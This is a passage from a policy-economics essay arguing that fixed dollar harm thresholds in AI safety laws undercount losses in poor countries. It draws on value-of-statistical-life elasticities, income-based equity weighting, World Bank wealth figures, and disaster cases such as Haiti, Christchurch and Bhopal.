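Viscusi and Masterman estimated the elasticity from 953 VSLs in 68 studies of how much more people earn in jobs with a higher risk of death. After correcting for the tendency of journals and researchers to leave out low or negative results, they found an elasticity of about 0.5 in the United States and 1.1 elsewhere. They could not statistically distinguish the second figure from 1, so they used 1 to calculate values for 189 countries, including the $45,000 for Burundi. The choice of elasticity makes a large difference to their averages for the World Bank's low-income group.

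| Elasticity | Basis | Average VSL in low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | American studies | $931,000 |
| 1.0 | Preferred for transfers between countries | $107,000 |
| 1.10 | Studies outside the United States | $67,000 |
| 2.0 | Lowest VSLs in the sample | $1,000 |

The last figure is hard to believe because it is less than two years' income in those countries. The first is also doubtful. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, wrote that elasticities of 0.4 to 0.6, which American agencies use for income growth over time, "appear nonsensical" for much poorer populations. With an elasticity of 0.52, the average Burundian would pay about $59 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, or 23 per cent of a year's income, compared with 1.7 per cent for the average American.

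The figure of 1 lies between these extremes, but the evidence for it comes from much richer places than Burundi. All but two of the sample's 13 countries outside the United States were high-income, and even the exceptions, India and Pakistan, had incomes per head over five times Burundi's. The regression also compares estimates within each study, so much of the evidence presumably concerns richer and poorer workers in the same country. The raw average was higher outside the United States ($15.6 million) than inside it ($13.0 million), although the foreign samples had lower incomes. Viscusi and Masterman attributed this to researchers abroad treating American results as a guide to what was publishable.

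Robinson and colleagues searched for direct evidence from the 172 countries that the World Bank had classed as low- or middle-income at some time in the previous 20 years, and found 26 studies that met their criteria. The studies covered 15 countries, none of which is still low-income. Nine used wages and 17 used surveys that asked people what they would pay to reduce a risk.

The surveys were not a very reliable record of what people wanted. Only ten of the 18 surveys in those studies tested whether people would pay more for a larger cut in risk, and only six of those ten clearly showed that they would. Someone who offers the same amount for a small cut as for a large one has probably not understood the probabilities.

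Robinson and colleagues then compared 15 of the estimates with an American VSL of $9.4 million. The implied elasticities ranged from 1.1 to 2.6, with a median of 1.4. But they had first dropped estimates that were less than 20 times annual income per head or far above the American ratio of about 160. Any estimate from a poorer country with a ratio below the American one must imply an elasticity above 1, so the upper cut-off removed estimates that implied an elasticity below 1. They thought those estimates were implausible, and they may be right, but the median is weak evidence that the elasticity exceeds 1. They saw no clear relationship between VSL and income across the studies.

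Malawi's income per head is $1,120 at purchasing power parity (PPP). The median income elasticity gives it a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $38,000, compared with $9.4 million for the United States. An elasticity of 1.1 gives about $123,000, and one of 2.6 gives $330, less than four months' income. Converting incomes at PPP rather than market exchange rates makes the income gap smaller, so the VSL is worth more years' income whenever the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the choice of conversion changes only the units.

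Surveys give similar results to the wage studies. In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi found elasticities of about 1.0 for lower-income countries and 0.55 for richer ones. Bojke, Costa-Font and colleagues have since developed an interim protocol for estimating VSLs in World Health Organization member states, again starting from income per head at PPP.

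We can therefore be fairly confident that poorer people pay much less for small reductions in risk, probably at least in proportion to their incomes. But the exact VSL for a country as poor as Burundi is mostly extrapolation. These payments also reflect what people do with the money they have, so they can't settle whether a public rule should give poorer people's losses less weight.

### A fixed sum as a threshold

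None of these elasticities enters an AI threshold directly. For property, defenders of unadjusted values can point to the cost of repair. In the earlier example of two burning cities, $200 million of local labour and materials would rebuild the 10,000 homes in the poor city. Recording $2 billion, the cost in the rich city, would overstate the resources lost in the fire by a factor of ten. This is a good answer to Meyer and Cooper's proposal to price all damage at rich-country rates, at least for things people can rebuild.

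The argument from rebuilding costs is weaker where nobody rebuilds. A family without savings or insurance may spend years in a shelter, and rebuilding costs don't include that harm. They also leave out the loss of land or records that no builder can restore.

Developers facing penalties can also reasonably expect to know when they have broken the law, and a fixed sum is easy to know in advance. A developer in New York or Illinois will have 72 hours to report an incident, and its lawyers can compare an early damage estimate with $1 billion. An agency or a court can later check the estimate against repair bills and insurance claims. Adjusting for local wealth would require choosing an index, a year, and whether to use the income of the victims, their city or their country, and the parties could dispute each choice.

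Unadjusted thresholds in the existing acts still leave some uncertainty, because the acts don't choose between repair cost and market price or name an exchange rate. Legislators could also remove much of the uncertainty about adjustment by writing a particular index into the statute, since certainty comes from having one clear method, whether or not that method adjusts the sum.

The argument about crash barriers hardly applies to AI thresholds. Burundians would have paid for the barriers, but AI developers pay to assess risks and report incidents. Developers may pass some of the cost on to customers. Even so, the duties apply mainly to the model and the company, so valuing losses in Burundi more highly would not noticeably reduce what Burundians can spend on food or schooling.

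### The missing transfers

Separating efficiency from distribution works only if someone handles distribution. In 1995 the governments that approved the IPCC summary accepted the separation for analysis, but added that it was valid for policy "only if" institutions for redistributing the costs of climate change existed or could be created. Rich countries' official aid has long been well below 1 per cent of their income, and nobody has built a system to compensate poor countries for every harm that an efficiency calculation undercounts.

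Burundians would prefer $50 in cash to $50 worth of crash barriers, but if the choice is between barriers and nothing, they should take the barriers. A donor who withholds the barriers because cash would be better, but then sends no cash, leaves them worse off. Because too little money is transferred to poor people, some economists give their losses extra weight in the calculation itself.

Defenders of unadjusted values can reply that safety rules are a clumsy way to help poor people. The rules benefit those who live near a particular hazard, whether or not they are the poorest, and some of the money may go on protection they value at a tenth of its cost. This is a strong point about programmes that spend money to help poor people, but it has less force against a threshold, which determines whose losses a developer must study and report. Cash does not replace that attention, because if an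 incident in Dhaka goes unreported, sending money there will not help regulators learn how the model failed.

### Harm that nobody chose

The wage studies observe people who take a dangerous job for more money, and the surveys ask people what they would pay to make themselves safer. A trader whose savings vanish in an AI-driven attack on her bank has made no such bargain. Meyer and Cooper raised this objection when they argued for willingness to accept, and economists' reasons for using willingness to pay leave it largely unanswered. Robinson and colleagues excluded surveys of willingness to accept partly because most policies spend money on improvements and do not compensate people for damage, but AI incidents are damage.

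They also thought that willingness-to-pay estimates were generally more reliable, which is a fair practical reason. In theory, the two measures should be close for a small risk, because a few dollars either way barely changes what a person can afford. But studies find large gaps between them, which economists don't understand well.

Even in theory, willingness to pay and willingness to accept differ when the loss is large. This makes the objection stronger for incident reports, which concern homes and savings that people have already lost, than for risk assessments, which concern small chances of harm. Switching to willingness to accept would still leave a gap between rich and poor, as Fankhauser and Tol pointed out in 1995.

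### The Summers memo

In December 1991, Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed an internal memo that took the logic of income-dependent values to its conclusion. It argued that the Bank should encourage more of the world's polluting industries to move to poor countries, and called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". The memo gave three reasons: illness and death cost less in lost earnings where wages are low, pollution does less additional harm where there is little of it already, and people demand a cleaner environment as they grow richer. The memo caused an outcry when it leaked, and Summers said he had not meant it as a serious recommendation.

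The VSLs from Viscusi and Masterman lead to a similar conclusion. Suppose a plant's fumes cause one expected death a year. The yearly harm is $9.6 million in the United States and $45,000 in Burundi, so moving the plant from the United States to Burundi appears to reduce the harm by more than $9.5 million a year, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. If weaker controls in Burundi raised the toll to 100 deaths a year, the measured harm would still be only $4.5 million, less than half the American figure.

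Viscusi and Masterman accept a milder version of this result, expecting efficient regulation to be stricter in richer countries. Defenders can add that countries tend to buy more safety as they grow richer, and that a poor town may want the plant's jobs despite the fumes. If the owners told residents about the danger and paid them enough to agree, both sides could gain. But the calculation shows a saving even if nobody pays the residents or asks them, and in that case the saving comes from harming people whose losses the analyst has priced low.

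A dollar trigger creates a similar but weaker incentive. A developer testing an AI agent on electricity networks is less likely to cause $1 billion of property damage in a poor city than in a rich one, so it is less likely to have to report a failure there. For a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the paperwork probably costs too little to determine where it runs a trial, but the publicity and scrutiny that follow a report could matter more.

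## The case for weighting losses by income

In the earlier example, an average American would pay up to $960 for crash barriers and an average Burundian up to $4.50, but each sum is about six days' income. A third group of economists builds on that similarity. They keep people's own valuations, as David Pearce did, and then multiply every loss by an equity weight, which is larger for poorer people because a dollar matters more to them.

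The economists whom campaigners attacked in 1995 helped develop this view. *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change* (Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, 2007) credits the disputed IPCC chapter with proposing equity weights for climate damage. Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce applied such weights to total climate damage in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages* (1997). In *Discounting and distributional considerations in the context of global warming* (1996, reprinted 2017), Azar and Sterner objected that economists commonly added up gains and losses across countries as if money had the same utility for everyone.

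### From diminishing returns to a weight

The derivation starts with one person's income and what that person gets out of it, which economists call utility. A common formula is:

utility = income^(1 − η) ÷ (1 − η), or the logarithm of income if η = 1

The number η (the Greek letter eta) determines how quickly extra money loses its importance as people grow richer. The slope of the curve gives the value of one more dollar:

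value of an extra dollar = 1 ÷ income^η

If η is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If η is 1, it is worth half as much to a person with twice the income, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

The next step is to assume that a society's welfare is the sum of everybody's utility. A small loss to someone in country i then lowers welfare by the loss multiplied by the value of a dollar at that person's income. The result is in units of utility, which nobody can compare with a price. To turn it back into money, the analyst divides it by the value of a dollar at some chosen reference income:

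weighted loss = loss × (reference income ÷ income in country i)^η

Everything after the multiplication sign is the equity weight.

Suppose AI-driven attacks hit two countries, one with an income of $60,000 per person and one with $2,000. In each country, 200,000 people each lose property worth 5 per cent of a year's income. The losses are $600 million in the rich country and $20 million in the poor one. The table weights these losses using the rich country's income as the reference.

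| η | Weight on the poor country's loss | Rich country | Poor country | Total | Poor country's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $600 million | $20 million | $620 million | 3% |
| 1 | 30 | $600 million | $600 million | $1,200 million | 50% |
| 1.5 | 164 | $600 million | $3,286 million | $3,886 million | 85% |

The existing dollar triggers use the method in the first row. At η = 1, equal percentage losses count equally. Azar and Sterner assumed this in their own estimate, in which a doubling of carbon dioxide reduced income by 1.5 per cent in rich and poor countries alike. At η = 1.5, losing 5 per cent of a small income counts over five times as much as losing 5 per cent of a large one.

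Equity weights do not override people's own choices, as a rich country's VSL does. On Viscusi and Masterman's figures, American incomes are about 213 times Burundian ones, so at η = 1 a Burundian's dollar gets a weight of 213. If Burundians have to pay $50 each for the crash barriers, the weight applies to both the $50 and the $4.50 that the barriers are worth to them, so the cost still exceeds the benefit. If Americans pay, only the benefit gets the weight, so it rises to $960 and the barriers pass. But giving each resident $50 in cash would count as a benefit of more than $10,000, so cash still comes out ahead of the barriers, in line with the residents' own preference.

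Weighting losses by income also addresses the argument that rebuilding costs less in poor countries. In *Handbook on Environmental Value Factors*, written for Germany's environment agency, Eser, Matthey and Bünger (2025) accept that repairs cost less there, but argue that giving up a euro for repairs hurts a poor household more than a rich one. They add that people in poor countries often suffer more from the same damage because they lack insurance and government aid.

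If incomes in the two burning cities are $60,000 and $2,000, a $200,000 home is worth a little over three years' income in the rich city, while a $20,000 home is worth ten years' income in the poor one. Weighting by income at η = 1 raises the poor city's loss of 10,000 homes from $200 million to $6 billion, three times the figure for the rich city. Meyer and Cooper's method would price every home at $200,000, which makes the two losses equal. Income weighting gives the poor city the larger loss because its families lost more relative to their incomes.

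Even this may be too low, because the formula is accurate only for small losses. On the logarithmic curve, someone who loses half a year's income suffers about 39 per cent more than the formula gives, since each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. The error is therefore larger when an attack ruins a few people than when it takes a little from everyone.

### One value for every life

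With a suitable η, the weights give every life the same value. Anthoff and colleagues used FUND, a computer model of climate damage, which sets the value of a statistical life at 200 times yearly income per person. That is $12 million in the rich country of the example and $400,000 in the poor one. At η = 1, the weight cancels the victim's income:

weighted VSL = 200 × income × (reference income ÷ income) = 200 × reference income

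With the rich country's income as the reference, a death in either country counts as $12 million. The weighting therefore removes the inequality in values that caused the 1995 protests, and it is consistent with poor people paying less for safety.

In its 2001 report, the IPCC used this result to defend a single average value of life. A passage titled *The Use of Average Damages* notes that many analysts found it unacceptable to impose different values of life in a policy that the international community decides together, so they apply an average everywhere. The IPCC accepted that the average is not what individuals would pay and called it an "equity adjusted" value. Citing Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce among others, it explained that using averages amounts to weighting incomes with η = 1, which it thought broadly consistent with how governments redistribute income. It quoted an estimate of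 about 1 million euros for the world average, which was then roughly $1 million.

The IPCC later overstated how firm this position had been. In *Issues related to the valuation of non-market aspects* (2007), the IPCC wrote that the 2001 report had "recommended" uniform average weights to treat all human beings as equal. In the 2001 passage, it had written only that the approach "may be a way" to reflect the equal value of lives from a global point of view, and had left national perspectives to be dealt with separately.

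Equity weights make lives count equally only if η matches the income elasticity of the VSL. If the VSL is proportional to income but η is 1.5, a death in the poor country counts as about $66 million, more than five times as much as a death in the rich one. If η is 1 but the VSL has an income elasticity of 1.4, the median Robinson and colleagues found, a death in the rich country still counts almost four times as much as one in the poor country. Someone who believes on principle that all lives have equal value therefore can't rely on equity weights, which give that result only if two numbers happen to match.

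Analysts should also apply equity weights only to local valuations, to avoid correcting for income twice. Anthoff and colleagues cite a warning from the economist James Mirrlees that prices estimated for things without a market may already reflect the distribution of income. If an analyst values every death at $1 million and then applies the weights, a death in the poor country counts 30 times as much as a death in the rich one.

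The same cancellation applies to any property whose price is proportional to local income. At η = 1, a home worth four years of local income counts the same in every country.

### The reference income

The formula also requires a choice of reference income, which changes the size of the weighted total but not how the poor country's losses compare with the rich country's. The table keeps η at 1 and uses the same two attacks. Its last two columns give the unweighted loss in each country that would reach a weighted threshold of $1 billion.

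| Reference income | Weighted total for both attacks | Loss needed in the rich country | Loss needed in the poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 (rich country) | $1,200 million | $1 billion | $33 million |
| $31,000 (average of the two) | $620 million | $1.94 billion | $65 million |
| $2,000 (poor country) | $40 million | $30 billion | $1 billion |

In every row, the rich country has to lose 30 times as many dollars as the poor one. But the weighted total for the same pair of attacks is either $1.2 billion or $40 million, depending on which country's dollar the analyst uses as the reference. So a threshold of "$1 billion, weighted" is undefined until the drafters name that reference.

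Anthoff and colleagues found an even wider spread in the damage from emitting a tonne of carbon. In one scenario, with η = 1 and no preference for present over future welfare, the damage was $26.30 without weights. With weights, it depended on the region whose income they used as the reference:

- $3.40 for sub-Saharan Africa
- $50.30 for the world average
- $269.40 for the United States
- $354.20 for Japan and South Korea

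The highest figure is about 100 times the lowest, although the physical damage, the victims' incomes and the value of η are identical. With sub-Saharan Africa as the reference, weighting actually reduces the total to about an eighth of the unweighted figure.

For climate economists, the choice of reference is mostly a matter of presentation. A different reference multiplies all the costs and benefits in an analysis by the same number, so a policy whose benefits exceed its costs will still pass. *Weight Factors in Cost-Benefit Analysis of Climate Change* (Azar, 1999) illustrates this with a simple model in which different weighting schemes gave very different damage totals but the same best level of emission cuts, because some of the schemes also require weights on the cost of cutting emissions. Weighting both damages and the cost of cuts made the best level of emissions much lower in the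 rich region but slightly higher in the poor region, where the cost of cuts also counts for more.

A fixed threshold lacks this protection, because changing the reference changes the weighted loss but not the $1 billion in the American acts. Anthoff and colleagues warned of a similar mistake in climate policy, where readers may compare damage weighted to the world average income with unweighted costs as if both were in the same unit. Tol had made a related error in 1999, when he weighted each future year's damage to the world's average income but discounted it at regional rates. This put his estimates off by a factor of about two.

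For cost-benefit analysis, Anthoff and colleagues recommend weighting losses relative to the income of the region making the decision. The region can then compare the weighted damage directly with its own costs, and it treats harm to others as if it had suffered the harm itself. For California or New York, this suggests using American or state income. Losses to people with the average income at home would have a weight of 1, so the $1 billion threshold would stay the same for them, while losses in poorer countries would reach it at a smaller dollar amount.

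A world-average reference gives a national government a strange result, although it sounds more neutral. In the example, the rich country would record its own $600 million loss as $310 million. *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change* (2008) objects that earlier weighting methods do not use domestic values for domestic losses. The paper proposes four alternatives, which differ in how much concern a country has for foreigners and how far it accepts liability for harming them. A legislature that writes a weighted threshold would have to decide the same questions.

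Weighting at η = 1 solves one problem with the existing acts, which do not address exchange rates. The formula then divides the loss by the victims' income before multiplying by the reference, so the loss and the income can both stay in local currency. Thresholds set as a share of income or output use the same arithmetic. At any other value of η, part of the conversion remains, and the choice between market rates and purchasing power parity matters again.

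### Weights in government practice

Germany's environment agency has recommended equity weights since the first edition of its handbook in 2007. In the current edition, dated December 2025, Eser and colleagues use German income as the reference. They value the worldwide damage from German greenhouse gas emissions as if the whole world were as rich as Germany. Their weights are inversely proportional to income (η = 1), so a loss of €1 counts ten times as much where people earn €500 a year as where they earn €5,000.

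The handbook gives a value of €1,000 in 2025 prices for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2026 if the welfare of future generations counts fully, and €350 if it counts for 1 per cent less with each year of delay. The German Environment Agency's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* page repeats the recommendation to use equity weights and illustrates it with homes that extreme weather destroys in richer and poorer countries, an example similar to the two burning cities.

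Eser and colleagues argue for weights because they think it is unrealistic to expect the people who cause damage to immediately compensate the people who suffer it, either between regions or between generations. They write that weights would be unnecessary if such compensation took place.

However, the handbook tells users to adjust its figures to local income levels when applying them to emissions or activities outside Germany. Harm abroad from German greenhouse gases is therefore priced at German income levels, while a poorer country using the handbook to assess its own factories would use lower prices. Because the decision-maker's income is the reference, the price of the same damaged field depends on which country is doing the assessment.

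In Britain, the Stern Review, an independent study that the Treasury published in 2006, also endorsed the approach. The IPCC's *History and present state of aggregate impact estimates* (2007) reports that equity weights raised the review's estimate of losses under unchecked warming from 14 to 20 per cent of consumption per head. Anthoff and colleagues write that the review argued for a framework like theirs but did not use it in its calculations for lack of time. The 20 per cent figure is therefore better read as a rough adjustment than as the output of a full weighted model.

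### The choice of η

No measurement can determine the right value of η. Anthoff and colleagues explain that economists can infer from behaviour how strongly people dislike risk, and so how quickly extra money becomes less important to an individual. But a society may care about inequality more or less than this suggests. Economists can also infer η from tax codes or foreign aid. Consistency with other policies is a good reason to use such a figure, but if a tax code is unfair, an η based on it will reflect that unfairness.

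Defensible values of η vary widely. David Pearce suggested 0.5 to 1.2 for climate policy in 2003, and the climate model PAGE2002 used 0.5 to 1.5. In the two-country example, the weight on the poor country's losses is 5.5 at η = 0.5 and 164 at η = 1.5. With the rich country's income as the reference, the poor country would reach a $1 billion threshold at $183 million of damage using the lower weight and at $6 million using the higher one.

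Climate results are a poor guide to how sensitive a threshold for AI harm would be to η. In the scenario above, lowering η from 1 to 0.5 raised the American-weighted damage from $269 to $741 a tonne, because η also affects how much analysts discount harm to future people, whom they expect to be richer. A lower η makes that discount smaller. An AI incident destroys property now, so the discount doesn't apply, and a lower η always means a smaller weight for the poor.

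Critics also point out that governments do not act as if they accepted such weights. At η = 1, taking a dollar from someone with an income of $60,000 is worthwhile if more than 3.3 cents of it reaches someone with an income of $2,000. Rich countries give far less aid than this would justify. The IPCC noted in 2007 that in most other policy areas the rich show less concern for the poor than the equity weights in many models imply. A legislature that adopted η = 1 only for AI incidents would apply a standard that it rejects in its own budget.

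Despite this inconsistency, unweighted dollars are not neutral. Adding them up sets η = 0, which assumes a dollar matters equally to a street trader and a millionaire. Hardly anyone believes that, and progressive tax systems are based on the opposite assumption. A weighted reporting threshold would also burden rich countries much less than a matching aid budget, because it transfers no money. Uncertainty about η is a better reason to choose a modest value than to choose zero.

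### Inequality within countries

Analysts usually calculate the weights from average incomes, which hide differences between individuals. Eser and colleagues ignore income differences within Germany, and the basic estimates of Anthoff and colleagues treat everyone in each of 16 world regions as having the same income. When Anthoff and colleagues allowed for differences between the countries in a region, the American-weighted damage rose from $269 to $352 a tonne. It reached $500 when they assumed those differences would widen over time. They still ignored inequality within each country, for lack of data.

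The accuracy of a weight based on average income depends on how losses are distributed. Suppose half the people in the poor country earn $500 and the other half $3,500, so the average is still $2,000. If everyone loses 5 per cent of their income, the average-income weight of 30 gives the right total at η = 1. If everyone loses $100, that weight gives a loss of $3,000 per person, but weighting each group separately gives about $6,900, because $100 is a fifth of the poorer group's income. The average-income weight therefore understates the harm from attacks that cost everyone a similar sum, such as one that burns out a common type of phone.

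A weight based on a country's average income can also overstate property losses, because the people who own valuable property in a poor country are often not poor. Suppose an AI agent wrecks a $50 million hotel in the poor country that belongs to investors in the rich one. The weight turns the loss into $1.5 billion, enough to pass the threshold, though no poor person lost any property. The same method gives a family on $15,000 in the rich country a weight of 1, though its own income would justify 4. Using the owners' incomes would correct both mistakes, but a developer with 72 hours to report an incident would seldom know them.

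## How much local wealth changes when a dollar trigger is met

Without equity weights, the distance between a disaster and a dollar trigger depends on how much property the victims had around them to lose. The number of people who must lose a given share of it is:

people = trigger ÷ (share lost × property per head)

Suppose an attack destroys a tenth of the property in a region. If the region had $50,000 of property per person, the loss is $5,000 per person, and the damage reaches $1 billion if 200,000 people live there. If the region had $5,000 of property per person, the damage reaches $1 billion only if 2 million people live there.

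### Property per head

Produced capital is the closest thing to a worldwide measure of property. In the World Bank's *Revisiting the Measurement of Comprehensive Wealth*, it includes factories, roads, urban land and intellectual property. It also includes what companies and governments own, which suits a trigger that counts anybody's property. The figures below are for 2018, in dollars at market exchange rates.

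| Country | Income group | Produced capital per head | People who must lose a tenth to reach $1 billion | People who must lose everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | $263,930 | 38,000 | 3,800 |
| Mexico | Upper-middle | $43,754 | 229,000 | 23,000 |
| India | Lower-middle | $6,138 | 1.6 million | 163,000 |
| Malawi | Low | $811 | 12.3 million | 1.2 million |

Malawi had 18 million people, and two-thirds of them would have to lose a tenth of their property to meet the dollar trigger. In the United States, the same proportional loss among the residents of a large suburb would be enough. About 325 times as many people would have to be affected in Malawi as in the United States.

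Malawi is poor even among poor countries. The average for all low-income countries was $3,176 per head, against $217,190 for high-income OECD members. That ratio of 68 to 1 is a better estimate of the general size of the bias, though it is probably too high.

One reason is farmland, which the Bank counts separately as natural capital. Cropland and pasture were worth about $3,000 per person in Malawi, several times as much as all its buildings, roads and machines. Adding farmland to both countries' totals cuts the ratio between the United States and Malawi from 325 to about 71. Whether farmland should be included depends on the incident, since a released crop disease could ruin it for years but an attack on a power grid would not damage it.

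The wealth gap also depends on the exchange rate used. *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2021* reports that total wealth per head in the OECD was 58 times the average in low-income countries at market rates, but 21 times at purchasing power parity. Total wealth includes people's future earnings as well as property. If the gap in produced capital shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 68 times to about 25 times.

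The Bank's method may also miss some of what poor people own. It adds up past investment and subtracts wear, so a house that a family built with its neighbours counts only if statisticians recorded the work. The Bank also values urban land at 24 per cent of other produced capital in every country, a rate that is very unlikely to fit both San Francisco and Lilongwe. But attacks seldom destroy land, so errors in its price matter less here than errors in the price of buildings.

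None of these corrections brings the gap close to 1, and the gap is not closing for the poorest countries. Middle-income countries nearly doubled their share of the world's wealth between 1995 and 2020, but the World Bank found that the low-income share had mostly stayed below 1 per cent. Low- and lower-middle-income countries together have half the world's people and 7 per cent of its wealth.

### The trigger as a share of output

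A billion dollars was about 0.003 per cent of American output in 2024 and about 9 per cent of Malawi's. These shares depend on a country's size as well as its wealth. The same sum was about 0.03 per cent of India's output and 3 per cent of Iceland's, although Icelanders are far richer than Indians. A share of national output therefore measures how badly a loss hurts a country's economy, but property per head is the better guide to how many people's losses it takes to reach the trigger.

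The gap in output per head is similar in size to the gap in property. According to Gill (2025), of the World Bank, high-income countries had 15.7 per cent of the world's people and 60.8 per cent of its output in 2022, while low-income countries had 8.9 per cent of the people and 0.6 per cent of the output. Output per head was therefore about 57 times as high in high-income countries. This ratio is relevant to a trigger that counts lost business, since a day's standstill costs roughly a day's output.

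The International Monetary Fund treats a loss of 0.5 per cent of a country's output as a major economic disaster. For a country that produces $200 billion a year, that is $1 billion. By a rough count, nearly 140 of the 193 members of the United Nations produced less than $200 billion in 2024. In any of them, a disaster could be major by the Fund's standard and still fall short of the $1 billion trigger. In the United States, a loss would have to exceed $140 billion to meet the Fund's standard.

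Each of the same 140 or so countries produces less in a year than the $200 billion or more that OpenAI's threshold requires. An incident could still pass that threshold by harming several countries at once, or by destroying property that took decades to build. Ethiopia's 109 million people had about $200 billion of produced capital in 2018, so an incident would have had to destroy practically every building, road and factory in the country to do $200 billion of property damage, and even that might not have been enough. In the United States, about 760,000 people have that much produced capital, based on the national average per person.

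### Losses in past disasters

There have been few large AI incidents, so most of the evidence on how dollar losses and human harm diverge comes from natural disasters. The fullest comparison is in *Economic Losses, Poverty and Disasters 1998-2017*, by the United Nations' disaster office (UNISDR) and the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters, a Belgian institute that keeps a worldwide disaster database. The report covers 7,255 floods, storms, earthquakes and other disasters, with losses in 2017 dollars.

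| | High-income | Upper-middle-income | Lower-middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of disasters | 27% | 30% | 29% | 14% |
| Share of deaths | 9% | 22% | 46% | 22% |
| Share of recorded losses | 65% | 26% | 8% | about 1% |
| Recorded losses from climate-related disasters | $1,432 billion | $567 billion | $194 billion | $21 billion |
| Those losses as a share of output | 0.41% | 0.60% | 1.14% | 1.77% |
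| Disasters with any recorded loss | 53% | 40% | 31% | 13% |

The $21 billion in the low-income column is the total for 20 years. Recorded damage from floods, storms, droughts, fires and heatwaves in all low-income countries combined therefore averaged about $1 billion a year, enough to meet the dollar trigger once. In 2024, the United States had 27 weather and climate disasters that cost at least $1 billion each, according to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

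Newer figures follow the same pattern. In its global assessment for 2025, the United Nations' disaster office estimated 2023 direct losses at about $70 billion in North America, or 0.23 per cent of output, and $4.3 billion in Micronesia, or 46 per cent of output.

Losses per disaster differ less between high-income and low-income countries than property per head does. Among disasters with a recorded loss, the average loss is about $1.8 billion in high-income countries and $0.2 billion in low-income ones. These averages are rough, because they come from rounded percentages and a few enormous disasters dominate them, but their ratio of about nine is still far below the ratio of 68 for property per head.

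Part of the explanation is that the same hazard hurts more people in a poor place. UNISDR reported that since 2000, disasters had killed 130 of every million people living in the affected areas of low-income countries, compared with 18 in high-income ones. They had injured, displaced or otherwise affected 7.8 per cent of people in those areas of low-income countries, compared with 1.3 per cent in high-income ones. If a hazard affects six times as many people in a poor place as in a rich one, and each has a sixty-eighth of the property and loses the same share of it, the damage in dollars is about an eleventh of the damage in the rich place.

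For the same physical harm, a poor country records perhaps 25 to 70 times less in dollars than a rich one, depending on the exchange rate. For the same storm or earthquake, it may record only about ten times less, because the disaster harms more people there. The first comparison is the right one for judging fairness, since people who have lost their homes are no better off because their neighbours have lost theirs too. The second is closer to what a developer would find if its model caused similar accidents in both places, assuming that weak buildings and poor emergency services make AI incidents worse in the same way they do natural disasters.

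### Losses that nobody records

The other likely reason for the smaller ratio is that poor countries mostly record damage from their worst disasters. No damage estimate exists for 87 per cent of the disasters in low-income countries. If most of those were small, leaving them out raises the average.

The gaps in the loss data also depend on the kind of harm. The database has a loss figure for 55 per cent of storms but only 11 per cent of heatwaves and other extreme-temperature events. Assessors can inspect the wreckage a storm leaves, but heat mostly kills people and disrupts work. An AI-driven attack that shut down pumps or erased land registers would also leave less physical damage to inspect than a storm, so its losses would be hard to estimate in dollars.

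Simply multiplying the recording gap by the price gap would be wrong, because a $1 billion loss in a country like Malawi is a national emergency, and foreign agencies would probably send a team to assess it. Records are more likely to be missing for losses that are large for the people affected but unremarkable to outsiders. Missing records therefore matter most in large, poor countries, where $1 billion of damage can be spread over many districts and never recorded as one total.

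Insurance has a similar effect. After a fire in a rich city, insurers receive claims within days, and specialist firms publish estimates of the total that the developer and the regulator can read. In most poor cities, few households have insurance, so no company has a reason to add up their losses. An uninsured house legally counts towards the trigger, but the developer may never learn what it was worth.

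Lack of insurance can also reduce the measured loss. If an insured owner replaces a damaged roof and claims the cost, while an uninsured owner patches the same damage with plastic sheeting, an assessor who counts repair spending will record a smaller loss for the uninsured family, even though it is worse off. A home on land without a legal title may also have no recorded market price. Such a home still counts under the American acts, but its owner has little paperwork to prove the loss.

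It is hard to say how much damage goes unrecorded. UNISDR contrasts recorded losses, which average $145 billion a year, with a World Bank estimate that disasters really cost $520 billion a year. But the Bank's figure measures lost well-being and in effect applies equity weights, so part of the gap comes from the difference in method rather than from unrecorded damage.

### Two earthquakes, a gas leak and two cyberattacks

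Individual disasters show the combined effect of property prices and counting only property. The estimates below come from different organizations using different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

| Event | Deaths | Estimated loss | More than $1 billion in property damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti earthquake, 2010 | More than 220,000 | $7.8 billion | Yes, about $4.3 billion |
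| Christchurch earthquakes, 2010–11 | 185 | About $30 billion | Yes, most of the total |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Several thousand at least | $470 million settlement | No |
| Costa Rica ransomware attacks, 2022 | None confirmed | About $30 million a day at first | No |
| Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack, 2025 | None | About $2.5 billion | Almost certainly not |

The Haitian government and international agencies jointly estimated the total loss from the January 2010 earthquake at about 120 per cent of the country's output the previous year. Damage to buildings and other physical assets made up 55 per cent of the loss, and lost production, lost wages and extra costs made up the rest. The property damage alone was over four times the American trigger.

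The earthquakes around Christchurch, New Zealand, began in September 2010, and the deadliest struck in February 2011. The New Zealand Treasury later estimated that rebuilding would cost about NZ$40 billion, or roughly US$30 billion. The earthquakes damaged about 150,000 homes, compared with about 313,000 damaged or destroyed in Haiti. Total property damage divided by the number of homes was about $200,000 in New Zealand and $14,000 in Haiti, even though a third of the Haitian homes were destroyed and most of the Christchurch homes were repairable.

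Both disasters caused far more than $1 billion in damage, so both would have met a trigger set at that amount. If each had caused a fifth as much damage, Christchurch would still have met the trigger, at $6 billion. Haiti would have fallen short, at about $860 million, even with more than 60,000 homes damaged or destroyed.

A pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, leaked toxic gas over the city on the night of 2 December 1984. The plant was run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The gas killed thousands of people and many farm animals but left the buildings standing. Hardly any of the harm was property damage, and local prices were not the reason, since a similar leak in a rich American town would also have left the houses intact. Only a casualty trigger would capture the main harm in either place.

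India at first sought about $3 billion from Union Carbide for the Bhopal gas leak but settled in 1989 for $470 million, an average of less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million people who eventually received compensation. If damage were measured by the settlement, one of the worst industrial disasters in history would reach less than half of a $1 billion threshold.

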